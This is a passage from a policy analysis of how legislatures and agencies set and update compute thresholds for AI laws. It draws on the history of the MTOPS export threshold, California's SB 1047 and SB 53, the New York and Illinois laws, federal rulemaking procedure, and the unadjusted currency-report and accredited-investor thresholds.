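Officials objected mainly because of who the buyer was. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency made 59 objections, 29 of them about Chinese telecommunications users that it thought had close military ties. The agencies together made 21 objections to exports to India, most of them after its nuclear tests in May 1998. Nine of the blocked or licensed exports were for buyers who had earlier received computers without a license, so the notices gave the government information that exporters had missed. The speed threshold served as a first filter, and officials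 made the main judgment afterwards, much as Heim and Koessler recommend for compute thresholds.

Some exporters avoided the process by canceling their license applications and selling computers that ran below 2,000 MTOPS. This was legal and probably what Congress wanted, but it shows how easily a seller can adjust a product to fit under a published threshold.

Commerce fell behind on the inspections. It had checked only 104 of the 390 computers that companies exported in the act's first year, or 27 percent. Of the unchecked computers, 187 were in China, which did not allow such visits before June 1998. In January 2002 a Commerce official told Congress that the backlog was about 700 computers, including some no longer advanced enough to be controlled.

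### The reasons for each increase

The White House justified each increase mainly by saying that computers at the old level had become too common for the government to control who bought them. In a statement on the 1999 increase, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, said it expected systems at the 1995 level to be available "in the tens of thousands" within months.

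Officials based the new numbers on the computer industry's product plans. By mid-2000 they expected a computer with eight Intel processors, which the manufacturer estimated at 12,251 MTOPS, so they set the license level at 12,300. They set the notice level at 6,500, just above the four-processor version's 6,250. In August 2000 they chose 28,000 because they expected a 26,000-MTOPS machine early the next year.

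GAO accepted that computers were getting faster but thought the rest of the argument weak. Its November review, the second GAO report that year titled *Export Controls* (1999), found that the President had written about the economic importance of the US computer industry but had not assessed how military uses of the computers newly freed from controls would affect national security. Nobody had defined "widely available" or "uncontrollable," so GAO couldn't test whether an eight-processor computer met either description. An industry study predicted sales of fewer than 200,000 such machines in 2000, mostly in the United States and friendly countries.

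The later justifications had similar gaps. The August 2000 report to Congress covered 22 military uses, but a government-sponsored study had listed 172 on computers up to 28,000 MTOPS. Defense officials told GAO that they lacked the resources for an independent review. The 2002 increase to 190,000 MTOPS was based on servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors. GAO's auditors judged that decision "analytically weak" and found that only one of 10 companies they surveyed had such a system, according to IT World Canada's *GAO*, an account of that year's audit.

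In its defense, the administration reasonably told Congress in 1999 that computers at every speed had military uses, so no level could separate dangerous machines from harmless ones. McLoughlin and Fergusson repeat a supporting anecdote that engineers designed the F-22 fighter on a Cray supercomputer rated at 958 MTOPS, less than half the original threshold. Defense officials later added that listing every military use would be impractical. GAO replied that the law required it, and that the President's 2006 report neither mentioned the difficulty nor indicated that the administration had asked Congress to relax the requirement.

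### Replacing the metric

Raising the threshold could not fix the flaws in MTOPS. GAO's *Export Controls* (December 2000) found that the rating depended heavily on a chip's clock speed and left out other factors in performance, such as how quickly the computer retrieves data from memory. Experts at a 1997 meeting had found that the rating could misstate real performance by a factor of two.

Clustering was a worse problem because a buyer could link many ordinary computers, none of which needed a license, into a system that performed at up to about 70,000 MTOPS. That was two and a half times the level the President had just set. GAO published a photograph of a cluster at a research center in India, a Tier 3 country. Clusters took more skill and labor to run than a commercial supercomputer, but GAO still concluded that the controls were ineffective, and changing the limit on single machines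 would not have fixed them.

A study commissioned by the Commerce and Defense Departments called MTOPS a poor benchmark in 1995, two years before Congress wrote it into law. In January 2001, President Clinton urged his successor to seek repeal of the 1997 provisions, but the House rejected a repeal amendment by 217 votes to 207 in May 2003. In December 2005, members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate their export controls, approved a metric called Adjusted Peak Performance to replace MTOPS. It counts additions and multiplications on numbers of 64 bits or longer and gives some types of processor more weight. It is measured in weighted teraflops, or trillions of weighted operations per second.

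McLoughlin and Fergusson thought the change might need congressional approval, since the statute referred to MTOPS. President Bush instead reported it to Congress in February 2006, along with a new level of 0.75 weighted teraflops. In *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006), GAO found that officials had not documented why they chose 0.75 over the alternatives. The new level removed the license requirement for all but one of 29 computers that Commerce had licensed with extensive conditions since 2002.

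Congress amended the export provisions in 1998, 1999 and 2000 but never updated its own figure. Section 1211 still gives the level as 2,000 MTOPS, "or such other" level as the President establishes.

### Number, waiting period or metric

The original threshold of 2,000 MTOPS was defensible when Congress chose it, since GAO concluded in 1998 that Tier 3 countries could not freely buy computers above that level from foreign suppliers. The threshold went out of date because chips improved, which Congress had foreseen and provided for.

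The waiting period made the threshold more outdated, though it was easy to shorten. It also encouraged officials to set levels for computers that did not exist yet. That worked tolerably in 1999 but badly in 2002, when few of the expected servers appeared. But the waiting period can't explain the 20 months before the first increase or the four years after 2002, when the President had the power to act and did not use it.

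The metric was the most serious failure because buyers could get the computing power that the law was supposed to keep from them by clustering computers. An outdated threshold only makes companies file unnecessary notices. The President could change the threshold in months, but replacing the metric took more than a decade after the first official warning.

The reports to Congress also failed as a check on the President. GAO found serious gaps in every report it reviewed, but every increase still took effect because the act only required the President to submit a report, whatever its quality.

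### How far the comparison holds

Like 10^26 operations, 2,000 MTOPS was a measure of computing used as a proxy for danger, and it didn't mark a point where danger began. The technology that both numbers measure also advances quickly. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) draw the same parallel with export controls in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, and recommend reviewing compute thresholds at least once a year.

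Training compute grows faster than the notice level did. If it grows fivefold a year, the largest training runs would become 2.2 times as large during a 180-day wait and about 30 percent larger during a 60-day wait. A legislature could accept either delay if the agency accounted for that growth when setting the threshold.

But an AI agency would probably move more slowly than that. Commerce could issue its export rules without a prior comment period because they fell under an exemption for foreign affairs, which would not normally cover a domestic reporting law. The MTOPS record therefore shows roughly how an adjustable threshold behaves when the rulemaking procedure is unusually quick.

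A threshold based on total operations also avoids the clustering problem, because a developer who links thousands of slow chips performs the same number of operations and still crosses it. Its comparable weakness is that training compute excludes other computing, such as the computing a model uses when it answers.

The Power Mac episode is unlikely to recur with AI models. Computers sold by the million, so an outdated threshold soon covered consumer goods, whereas training runs are few and expensive. Clark estimated in 2024 that a run of 10^26 operations would cost $69 million. If chips improved by 49 percent a year from then, the same run would not cost $2,000, the price of a desktop, until about 2050. An outdated AI threshold would burden medium-sized developers long before it affected hobbyists.

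The usual argument for raising the MTOPS level was that similar computers were widely available. That was a good reason to relax an export control, which loses its purpose when a hostile government can buy the same computer elsewhere. The argument does not apply to a reporting law, which still gives the government information when many companies can train a similar model. If that model is dangerous, its spread may be a reason to require more reports.

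## Numbers that only the legislature can change

Congress let the President raise the MTOPS level. If it had not, exporters would have been filing notices for ordinary office computers by 2004. California, New York and Illinois have not given anyone a similar power over their 10^26 thresholds, so each legislature has to pass a new act to change its number.

A legislature can keep control of a compute threshold in several ways. It can write the number into the act with no process for reviewing it. It can also require an agency to study the number at set intervals and recommend changes, though the number stays the same until the legislature changes it. Or it can let an agency propose a new number as a formal rule, which takes effect only if the legislature approves it.

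Legislators have the final say under all of these arrangements, which differ in who, if anyone, has to do the preparatory work. California has tried more of the options than any other state, in two successive bills by Senator Wiener.

### SB 1047: from equivalent performance to a cost floor

The version of SB 1047 that the California Senate passed in May 2024 covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also covered a model trained with less compute if it could reasonably be expected to perform as well on common benchmarks for leading models as a model trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024.

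This equivalence test let the threshold fall as algorithms improved, without a new act. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, a developer in 2027 could use about 3.7 × 10^24 operations to match a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024, and the bill would have covered the newer model.

The test, however, would have been hard to apply. A developer would have had to predict benchmark scores before training, and the definition named no benchmark. The definition also required a model for comparison, and Epoch AI's list contains no model released in 2024 with an estimate above 10^26. An agency could have helped by publishing an equivalent compute figure each year. But *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* warns that, under a federal statute with similar wording, developers could challenge such a figure in court unless Congress had explicitly authorized the agency to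 set it.

Amendments in the State Assembly replaced the equivalence test with a cost floor of $100 million, based on average cloud prices at the start of training. The May version had covered any model that met either test, which reduced the risk of missing capable models. Under the amended bill, a model had to exceed both the compute figure and the cost floor, so models that were cheap to train were excluded. A separate threshold for developers who fine-tuned a covered model was initially 3 × 10^25 operations, and the final version added a cost floor of $10 million.

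The same amendments gave a state body power over the compute figures. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for the June hearing, a new Frontier Model Division would have issued regulations by January 1, 2027, and every year after. It would have answered to a five-member board with seats for industry, academia and the open-source community. The final bill gave this power to the Government Operations Agency instead.

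The cost floor limited this power more than it might appear. On Clark's 2024 estimate, 10^26 operations cost $69 million, so $100 million bought somewhat more than that. If chips improved by 49 percent a year, the same sum would have bought over three times as much by 2027:

($100 million ÷ $69 million) × 10^26 ≈ 1.45 × 10^26 operations in 2024

1.45 × 10^26 × 1.49^3 ≈ 4.8 × 10^26 operations in 2027

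An agency that lowered the compute figure to 10^25 in 2027 would have covered no additional models, because any run below about 4.8 × 10^26 operations would have cost less than the $100 million floor. The agency could have raised the effective threshold but not lowered it. *Legal Considerations* argued that the floor would make no difference at first, since a 10^26 run then cost more than $100 million. By Clark's figures, a run of that size cost that much only with an allowance for bugs and failed runs.

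In response to fears that the bill would burden startups, the committee presented the fixed $100 million floor as an advantage. It stressed that the figure was "baked into the definition" and that only future legislation could change it.

### SB 53: from regulations to recommendations

Newsom thought a law based on size was inadequate, even if the number was updated often. In his veto message, reprinted in the same committee's *SB 53* (2025), he objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security," since smaller specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also called adaptability "critical."

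After the veto, Newsom commissioned a working group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. In its June 2025 report, the group advised policymakers to provide ways to update the numbers in a definition and "to change the metrics altogether."

The July 2025 draft of Wiener's next bill, SB 53, would have let the state's Attorney General update the definition of a "large developer" through rulemaking, according to that month's committee analysis. Amendments on September 5 replaced this power with an annual report from the Department of Technology. The committee listed this among several changes that narrowed the bill to meet opponents' concerns, but it did not record who had asked for it. Companies had an obvious reason to object to the power, since the Attorney General also enforces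 the act in court and so would have decided both whom the law covered and whom to sue.

Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025. It keeps the 10^26 figure from SB 1047, which he had vetoed, but gives the executive branch less power to change it. That limit is easier to defend in SB 53 because a crude threshold does less damage when a law's duties are light. SB 53 mostly requires companies to publish and report information, whereas SB 1047 would have prohibited them from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk.

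SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to advise on whether and how to change three definitions: frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer, the last of which includes a revenue test (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*). The Legislature must adopt any change, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes. Much of the section's wording comes from SB 1047, which would have had a state body make changes by regulation. Both bills set a first deadline of January 1, 2027, followed by annual updates, and both aimed to keep definitions in line with technological developments, scientific literature and widely accepted national and international standards.

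The purpose of the updates also changed. The June 2024 version of SB 1047 directed the state body to cover models that posed "the greatest risk of enabling critical harms," while SB 53 directs the department to recommend a definition that covers models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development." A threshold that follows the frontier has to rise over time, but one based on risk might have to fall.

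People have read SB 53's duty as a way to lower the threshold and as a way to raise it. The committee expected that more efficient training might reduce the compute needed for a model capable of catastrophic harm, which is a reason to lower the number. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a law firm's guide, describes the duty as a response to "scope creep" as more developers cross the threshold, which is a reason to raise it. The wording fits Orrick's reading better. But the department must also consider evidence relevant to the act's purposes, and because the act is about catastrophic risk, the department has some room to recommend a lower figure.

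The department has to take five factors into account:

- similar thresholds in international standards and in federal law, guidance or regulations, aligning with any definition in a federal law or regulation as far as the act's purposes allow
- the views of academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies
- how well a developer can tell, before training or deploying a model, whether the act will apply to it
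- how complex it is to work out who is covered, with a preference for simpler tests
- whether people other than the developer can verify the answer

The committee wrote that the department could recommend criteria based on capabilities instead of compute. However, the preference for early and simple tests makes that unlikely, since capability tests need a finished model. The verification factor favors compute as a criterion less than one might expect, because Epoch AI could precisely estimate compute for only a minority of large models from public information.

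The first report was not yet due in early December 2026. The California Department of Technology invited public input and promised to review comments received before June 1, 2026. California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, a state register's entry for the report, listed the January 1 deadline but no filing as of August.

Even if the Legislature responded promptly and adopted a new threshold in 2027, it would apply from 2028, because California acts normally take effect on January 1 of the year after they pass, as SB 53 did. By then, the largest training runs would have grown about fivefold since the department reported.

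### New York and Illinois

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after legislators agreed to amend it. She signed the amendments, in the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), on March 27, 2026. They bring the act close to SB 53 and take effect on January 1, 2027. Section 1420 defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations.

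A new office in the Department of Financial Services will administer the law. From January 2028, it must send an annual report to the governor and legislative leaders that includes "recommended updates to this article, if any." This duty is weaker than California's because the office must report on safety incidents but does not have to review the 10^26 threshold.

Section 1429 also authorizes the office to adopt rules "to implement the provisions of this article as needed" and to consider additional reporting or publication requirements. California's Department of Technology lacks this power. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) calls the office's authority broad and contrasts it with California's law.

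The office's rulemaking power probably doesn't extend to the threshold. Section 1429 does not mention definitions, and *Legal Considerations* says that a regulation can generally clarify a statutory definition but not override it. A rule explaining how to count operations in an unusual training run would clarify the definition, but a rule replacing 10^26 with 10^25 would contradict the act. The office can therefore add requirements for companies the law already covers, but it has no clear authority to extend the law to others.

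Illinois gives its agency less power than New York does. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, passed as SB 315, uses the same 10^26 figure. The Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security must consult the Attorney General and report to the General Assembly and the governor by January 1, 2029, and every year after that. As in New York, the report includes recommended updates, "if any." The act's sections on definitions and duties do not let any agency change a definition, and they have no general rulemaking clause like New York's.

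The legislatures of California, New York and Illinois may each hesitate to be the first to change their threshold. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that New York and California require identical safety frameworks and transparency reports, so a company can prepare one set of documents for both states. OpenAI has said that the three states' laws "are beginning to create a de facto national framework," according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. A state that changed its number alone would disturb that arrangement. California's list of factors includes federal and international thresholds but not those of other states, although companies that want a uniform figure could raise them with the department.

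### Two bills in Congress

Members of Congress have proposed requiring officials to recommend changes to a threshold and creating a process for approving them. The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, introduced in December 2024, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations if they were general-purpose or designed for work in sensitive fields such as biology or nuclear development. At least every two years, the Secretary of Commerce would have had to send Congress "recommended changes, if any" to that definition, based on whether models could pose chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended two weeks later.

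The bill set the 10^26 definition "except as provided in subparagraph (B)," which was headed "Alternate definition." Oddly, subparagraph (B) contained only the duty to recommend changes, and did not explain when or how a recommendation would become law. The most natural reading is that Congress would have had to pass an act. But if the Secretary had recommended a higher number, a company wanting to avoid the law might have argued that the recommendation was enough, an argument that one more sentence in the bill would have ruled out.

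Two years is also a long time between reports. At the growth rates used earlier, the largest training runs would grow to 25 times their size in that time, and the compute needed for a given capability would fall to a ninth of what it was.

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, starts with the same number. The Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition by rule, but it would take effect only after Congress received the rule and a joint resolution approving it was "enacted into law."

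The Secretary could propose replacing compute with a different test, which is a wider power than the one in SB 1047, which covered only the compute figures. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes the clause as a way for lawmakers to decide when and how to adjust the threshold as algorithms improve.

But Congress could do that without the clause, since it can always pass an act with a new definition. The procedure gives Congress a detailed proposal from a department with technical staff, in a form it can approve as it stands. It also adds delay, because the Secretary would have to prepare a rule before Congress voted. The bill provides no deadline for that vote and no special procedure to speed it up. The Secretary "may" propose a definition but doesn't have to, so the bill lacks the regular review of the threshold that the 2024 bill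 required. However, the Secretary would have to update a broader plan for federal oversight every year, and could raise the problem there.

The two bills attach much heavier duties to the threshold than the state laws do. Under the 2024 bill, federal officials could have prohibited a developer from deploying a covered model. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would ban deployment unless the developer took part in a federal testing program, and would fine violators at least $1 million a day. Whoever sets the threshold would then decide which companies need the government's cooperation to sell a product, which is a good reason for Congress to keep that power.

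| Law or bill | Who recommends or proposes changes | When | How the number changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Department of Technology | Yearly, by January 2027 | New act |
| New York, RAISE Act | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Yearly, from January 2028, if any | New act |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security | Yearly, by January 2029, if any | New act |
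| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act (lapsed) | Secretary of Commerce | At least every two years, if any | New act, on the most natural reading |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act (not enacted) | Secretary of Energy | Whenever the Secretary chooses | Rule and joint resolution |

### Why Congress can't approve a number without a law

The Supreme Court's decision in INS v. Chadha (1983) prevents Congress from letting a committee or a single chamber approve the new definition. The Attorney General had suspended the deportation of Jagdish Chadha, who had overstayed a student visa. The House of Representatives reversed the suspension by passing a resolution on its own, as an immigration statute allowed. The Court held that the resolution was legislation because it changed the legal rights of people outside Congress, so both chambers had to pass it and the President had to have the chance to sign or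 veto it.

The same reasoning applies to a compute threshold, because changing it alters which companies have legal duties. A clause that let the Senate alone block an agency's new number, or the House alone put one into force, would be invalid. A joint resolution avoids the problem because it goes through the same steps as a bill. Under the words "enacted into law" in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, a resolution passed by both chambers also needs the President's signature or a vote to override a veto.

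This gives the President a great deal of influence, because the Secretary of Energy serves at the President's pleasure and is unlikely to propose a number the President opposes. Congress can pass its own act to set a different number, but it may need two-thirds of each chamber to override a veto. Chadha concerns the US Constitution's rules for Congress, so state legislatures have to consult their own constitutions.

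### The case for leaving the number with legislators

The argument from legitimacy is stronger for compute thresholds than for most technical figures, because an agency that updates one may have to decide what the law is for as well as do the arithmetic. California's change from models with "the greatest risk" to models "at the frontier" shows how much a few words can matter. *Legal Considerations* adds that a very broad delegation would let unelected officials decide which models count as frontier models.

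A legislature could answer this objection by stating the law's purpose clearly and leaving the calculation to an agency, but it would have to anticipate which measurements the agency might need. An agency that can change only the compute figure can't switch to another metric if compute stops being a useful one, whereas a legislature can replace the whole definition at any time. The working group thought a change of metric might become necessary.

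A fixed number also gives companies certainty. This matters politically, as the assurance in the SB 1047 analysis shows, because small developers will accept a law more readily if they know that a regulator can't extend it to them later. A fixed threshold protects them less than it appears to, however, because a company whose training runs grow with the rest of the industry will eventually cross it without any change in the law.

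The best argument for legislative control is probably that it protects against a change of administration. President Trump revoked the federal reporting requirement on his first day in office, but a new governor can't revoke SB 53 that way, or order an agency to raise its threshold to 10^30, which would leave the act in place with nobody to regulate. This protection applies only against the state's own executive branch, since a later legislature can repeal the act and federal law may override it. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that Trump has directed federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they think go beyond a "minimally burdensome national standard."

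### Whether legislatures act on recommendations

The legislature may, however, ignore the recommendations it receives. There seem to be no general figures on how often legislatures act on such reports, so the argument rests on a few examples.

Congress's record with supercomputers is discouraging, because it never updated the threshold it had set and the House voted down repeal. But Congress amended the export provisions three times, so it could maintain the law when enough members cared. It also had less reason to change the threshold itself, because the President could do so.

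State legislatures have recently moved much faster. New York's amending bill appeared on January 8, 2026, and became law 78 days later, which is quicker than most agencies can finish a rulemaking. But the governor had agreed with legislators to amend the act before she signed it, as part of the bargaining over a new law that many people were watching. The bill's speed is therefore weak evidence of how quickly a legislature would revise a threshold three or four years later, when the affected companies have adapted to it and few voters have heard of it.

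A duty to recommend changes can help get a statutory threshold amended if the report is good. A good report gives a sympathetic legislator a specific number and the reasons for it, and it lets critics point to a government document showing that the current threshold no longer works. California's duty is the most likely to produce such a report because the department must address each definition and weigh known factors. But the presidential reports on supercomputers were poor even though the statute specified their contents, and SB 53 doesn't provide for anyone to review the quality of the department's work.

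Legislators could give themselves a stronger reason to act by letting part of the law expire. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would end its testing program after seven years unless Congress renewed it, so supporters would have to reopen the subject even if the Secretary never proposed a new definition. An expiry date is risky because opponents could end the program by blocking a vote. Seven years is also far too long to leave the threshold unchanged, since the largest training runs would grow about 78,000-fold in that time at the current rate.

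The 1997 export act and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill differ in what happens when Congress does nothing. Under the act, the President's new level took effect after a waiting period unless Congress passed a law to stop it. Under the bill, the Secretary's new definition would take effect only if Congress passed a law to approve it. Because passing laws is difficult, a threshold would be harder to change under the bill. Unless Congress revisits AI every year or two, the bill's 10^26 threshold is likely to last a long time, whatever agencies recommend.

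## How US agencies change a number by rule, and how often they do

A federal agency with power over a threshold can change it by issuing a rule, without waiting for Congress. This usually takes months or years, though a rule can sometimes take effect at once. An agency may also never start the process. The Treasury Department still makes banks report cash transactions above $10,000, a figure it chose in 1972. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates investment markets, still uses income and wealth tests from the early 1980s to decide who may buy many private investments.

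### The steps of a rulemaking

If Congress let the Commerce Department set the compute threshold in a reporting law, officials who wanted to raise it from 10^26 to 10^27 operations would first need evidence. This could include developers' reports, forecasts of how many models would exceed each threshold, and estimates of what the paperwork costs. They would then write a proposed rule with the new number and their reasons for it.

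The draft goes to the White House, where the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) consults other agencies and checks the estimates of costs and benefits. *Legal Considerations* says this usually delays a rule by several months. OIRA reviews only significant rules, but a new threshold would probably count as one, because Commerce's 2024 proposal on AI reporting did even though it covered at most 15 companies.

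Commerce then publishes the proposal in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and takes public comments, commonly for 30 to 60 days. It must respond to the important comments and may change the number because of them. The final rule goes through OIRA again and normally takes effect 30 to 60 days after publication.

The executive order on these reviews gives OIRA up to 90 days for each. Two full reviews, a 30-day comment period and a 30-day wait add up to 240 days, not counting time for research, drafting or reading comments. If training compute grows fivefold a year, the largest runs would almost triple in size in those 240 days.

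Real rulemakings are often much slower. GAO reviewed 16 rules in 2009 and found that they had taken about four years on average, with a range from about one year to nearly 14. A change to a single number should usually be quicker. For example, the SEC's proposal to widen its definition of an accredited investor appeared in the Federal Register (2020) in January, and the SEC adopted the changes that August. But an agency that took four years to change a compute threshold would accomplish little, because the largest training runs would grow 625-fold in that time.

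Once the rule is final, people it harms can sue. They can argue that the agency exceeded its powers, skipped a required step or gave poor reasons, and a court that agrees can suspend or cancel the rule. This is one reason agencies take so long to explain their rules.

Courts have also become more willing to find that an agency lacked the power it used. Until 2024, they had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended that requirement in Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo. In West Virginia v. EPA (2022), it had already required clear authorization from Congress before an agency decides a matter of great economic or political significance. *Legal Considerations* gives the example of a 2010 Energy Department rule that defined a "small electric motor" as one with 0.25 to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that a motor above 1 horsepower was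 not small, and lost because the court deferred to the department. The department would have a weaker case today, because the statute never explicitly let it define the term. An express power to set the number of training operations is safer than a general power to carry out the act, because it leaves no vague phrase for a court to interpret.

### Faster routes

An agency can issue an interim final rule, which takes effect before the agency collects comments. To do so, it must either qualify for an exemption, such as the foreign affairs exemption that covered the MTOPS rules, or show "good cause," meaning that the normal procedure would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. In October 2023, for instance, the Bureau of Industry and Security waived the usual 30-day wait when it restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China.

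A compute threshold that slowly goes out of date is a poor candidate for this route because the problem is predictable. The agency would have a better argument if tests unexpectedly showed that models well below the threshold could help someone make a biological weapon.

In March 2025, Treasury used an interim final rule to exempt US companies from the Corporate Transparency Act, which required companies to tell the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury bureau, who really owned them. Willkie's *FinCEN announces the end of BOI reporting for U.S. businesses* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the August 2026 rule that made the exemption permanent. According to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026), Treasury will also delete what US persons had already reported.

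State attorneys general have challenged the final rule and asked the court to stop the deletion. According to Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule*, the reporting duty could return for US companies if the states win. But those companies had already been exempt for 17 months when the final rule was issued. An agency with unlimited power to raise a compute threshold could similarly leave an AI reporting law covering few or no companies.

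Agencies also use direct final rules, which take effect on a stated date unless someone files a serious objection. If someone does, the agency withdraws the rule and starts again with an ordinary proposal. This works for corrections and other uncontroversial changes. A new compute threshold would change which companies the law covers, so somebody would almost certainly object.

These exceptions are common. GAO reported in 2012 that agencies had skipped the proposal stage for about 35 percent of major rules and 44 percent of other rules between 2003 and 2010. Congress can also speed up the procedure for a particular number by shortening the comment period or setting a deadline for the final rule.

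Agencies sometimes stop applying a duty before they change the rule. FinCEN excused investment advisers from new anti-money-laundering requirements in an order dated August 5, 2025. The next month it proposed postponing the requirements from 2026 to 2028, and it later made the postponement final.

### The $10,000 currency report

The Bank Secrecy Act required Treasury to collect reports that would be highly useful to investigators, but let the department set the reporting threshold. Treasury's 1972 rule required a currency transaction report for cash transactions above $10,000. GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) calculates that this was equivalent to about $72,880 in 2023. Inflation had therefore reduced the threshold by 86 percent in real terms without anyone deciding to lower it.

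Banks, casinos and other businesses filed roughly 167 million of these reports in fiscal years 2014 to 2023. If the threshold had kept up with inflation, they would have filed at least 90 percent fewer each year. Over the same decade, law enforcement agencies opened only about 5.4 percent of the reports through FinCEN's search system.

The other reports may still have been useful. Nearly all the law enforcement agencies with direct access told GAO they used the reports and thought them important. An investigator can't know in advance which reports will matter, and a larger database is more likely to contain the right name. The IRS (2026) says its criminal investigators searched the currency reports an average of 866,178 times a year in fiscal years 2023 to 2025. Still, GAO concluded that FinCEN could collect fewer reports without making them less useful, and named a higher threshold as one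 way.

Over five decades, Treasury changed many parts of the system but kept the threshold the same. In 1987 it required banks to add together a customer's transactions over a day, and in the late 1990s it exempted some low-risk customers. The form now has 57 fields, some of which investigators rarely use.

Congress tried to prompt a decision with the Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020, which ordered Treasury to review the threshold and report by January 2022. Treasury still hadn't issued the report in July 2024, two and a half years after the deadline. Officials told GAO that they had competing priorities, including other tasks from the same act.

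Members of Congress have since proposed to set a new figure themselves. A March 2025 House bill, summarized in LegisTrack's *Financial Reporting Threshold Modernization Act* (2025), would raise the threshold to $30,000 and adjust it for inflation every five years. An October 2025 Senate bill, reproduced by congress.wiki (2025), would give Treasury 180 days to make the same increase. FinCEN's director, Andrea Gacki, told questioners from both parties that the thresholds were "being discussed at the highest levels of Treasury leadership." However, MLex, a regulatory news service, reports that a related rule proposal did not include a change.

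FinCEN moved much faster at the Mexican border, even while its review of the national threshold was years overdue. In 2025 it ordered certain money services businesses there, such as check cashers and money transmitters, to report cash transactions above $200, which was 98 percent below the national threshold. It then replaced that order with one starting at $1,000, according to PolicyRisk's *Border Bucks Beware*. Blankenship (2026) reports in *FinCEN Expands Reporting Rules for $1,000 Cash Transactions* that the $1,000 threshold still applied to businesses in parts of Texas and New Mexico in September 2026.

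FinCEN and the Federal Reserve had planned to make financial firms keep records of some cross-border transfers of $250 or more, down from the national threshold of $3,000. They withdrew the plan in November 2026, six years after proposing it, according to Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan*. The threshold remains at $3,000, according to EconoTimes' *FinCEN and Fed Withdraw $250 Cross-Border Transfer Proposal* (2026).

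### The accredited-investor tests

Companies that sell shares to the public have to publish detailed information. They can avoid much of this by selling privately to accredited investors, who the SEC presumes can judge an investment or bear a loss. A person can qualify with a net worth above $1 million, excluding their main home, or an income above $200,000 a year ($300,000 jointly with a spouse).

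The SEC adopted the accredited investor definition in 1982 and has never adjusted its dollar amounts for inflation. Prices roughly tripled over the next 40 years, so the $1 million test would now be above $3 million if it had kept pace. In 1983, 1.51 million households qualified, or 1.8 percent of all households. Cooley PubCo (2023), a legal blog, reports that SEC staff estimated 24.3 million qualified in 2022, or 18.5 percent, and attributed the increase largely to the lack of adjustment. Dorsey's *SEC Review of Accredited Investor Definition* (2023) cites an SEC estimate that the share could reach 31 percent by 2032 if nothing changes.

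These are counts of households, which can include people who would not qualify by themselves. Carman, Chin and colleagues (2025) surveyed individuals for the SEC in *Exploring Accredited Investors and Private Market Securities Ownership* and found that 12.6 percent qualified, mostly through net worth. Accredited investors also scored higher on financial literacy and numeracy than others. The accreditation tests therefore still select a more knowledgeable group, though a far larger one than the SEC chose in 1982.

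The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires the SEC to review the definition every four years, which gives it regular chances to revisit the dollar amounts. The 2023 review contained no proposal to change them. The SEC has changed other parts of the definition. In 2011 it excluded the value of an investor's home, as Dodd-Frank required, and in 2020 it let people qualify through certain professional credentials. In September, the SEC (2026) asked for comments on adding an exam and further credentials, including accounting licenses. Its announcement does not mention the dollar amounts.

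The same agency updates a similar figure on schedule. Investment advisers may charge performance fees only to "qualified clients," who must also pass a wealth test, and Dodd-Frank requires the SEC to adjust that test for inflation every five years. The SEC's *Performance-Based Investment Advisory Fees* (2026) gave notice of the latest adjustment in March. Open Legal Blog Archive's *SEC Increases Qualified Client Thresholds Effective June 29, 2026* (2026) reports that the new amounts took effect on June 29, at $1.4 million under the adviser's management or a net worth of $2.7 million. The SEC has the staff and data to adjust a wealth test, but of the two tests it adjusts only the one Congress requires it to.

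Inflation made banks report more transactions under the currency reporting rule, which increased regulation. It also brought more investors under the accredited-investor definition, which reduced regulation by removing their protection. An old compute threshold in a reporting law would increase reporting, as the currency rule did.

### Two Commerce rules at 10^26

The Commerce Department has written two rules that use a threshold of 10^26 operations, one for reporting and one for exports. The Trump administration abandoned both in 2025.

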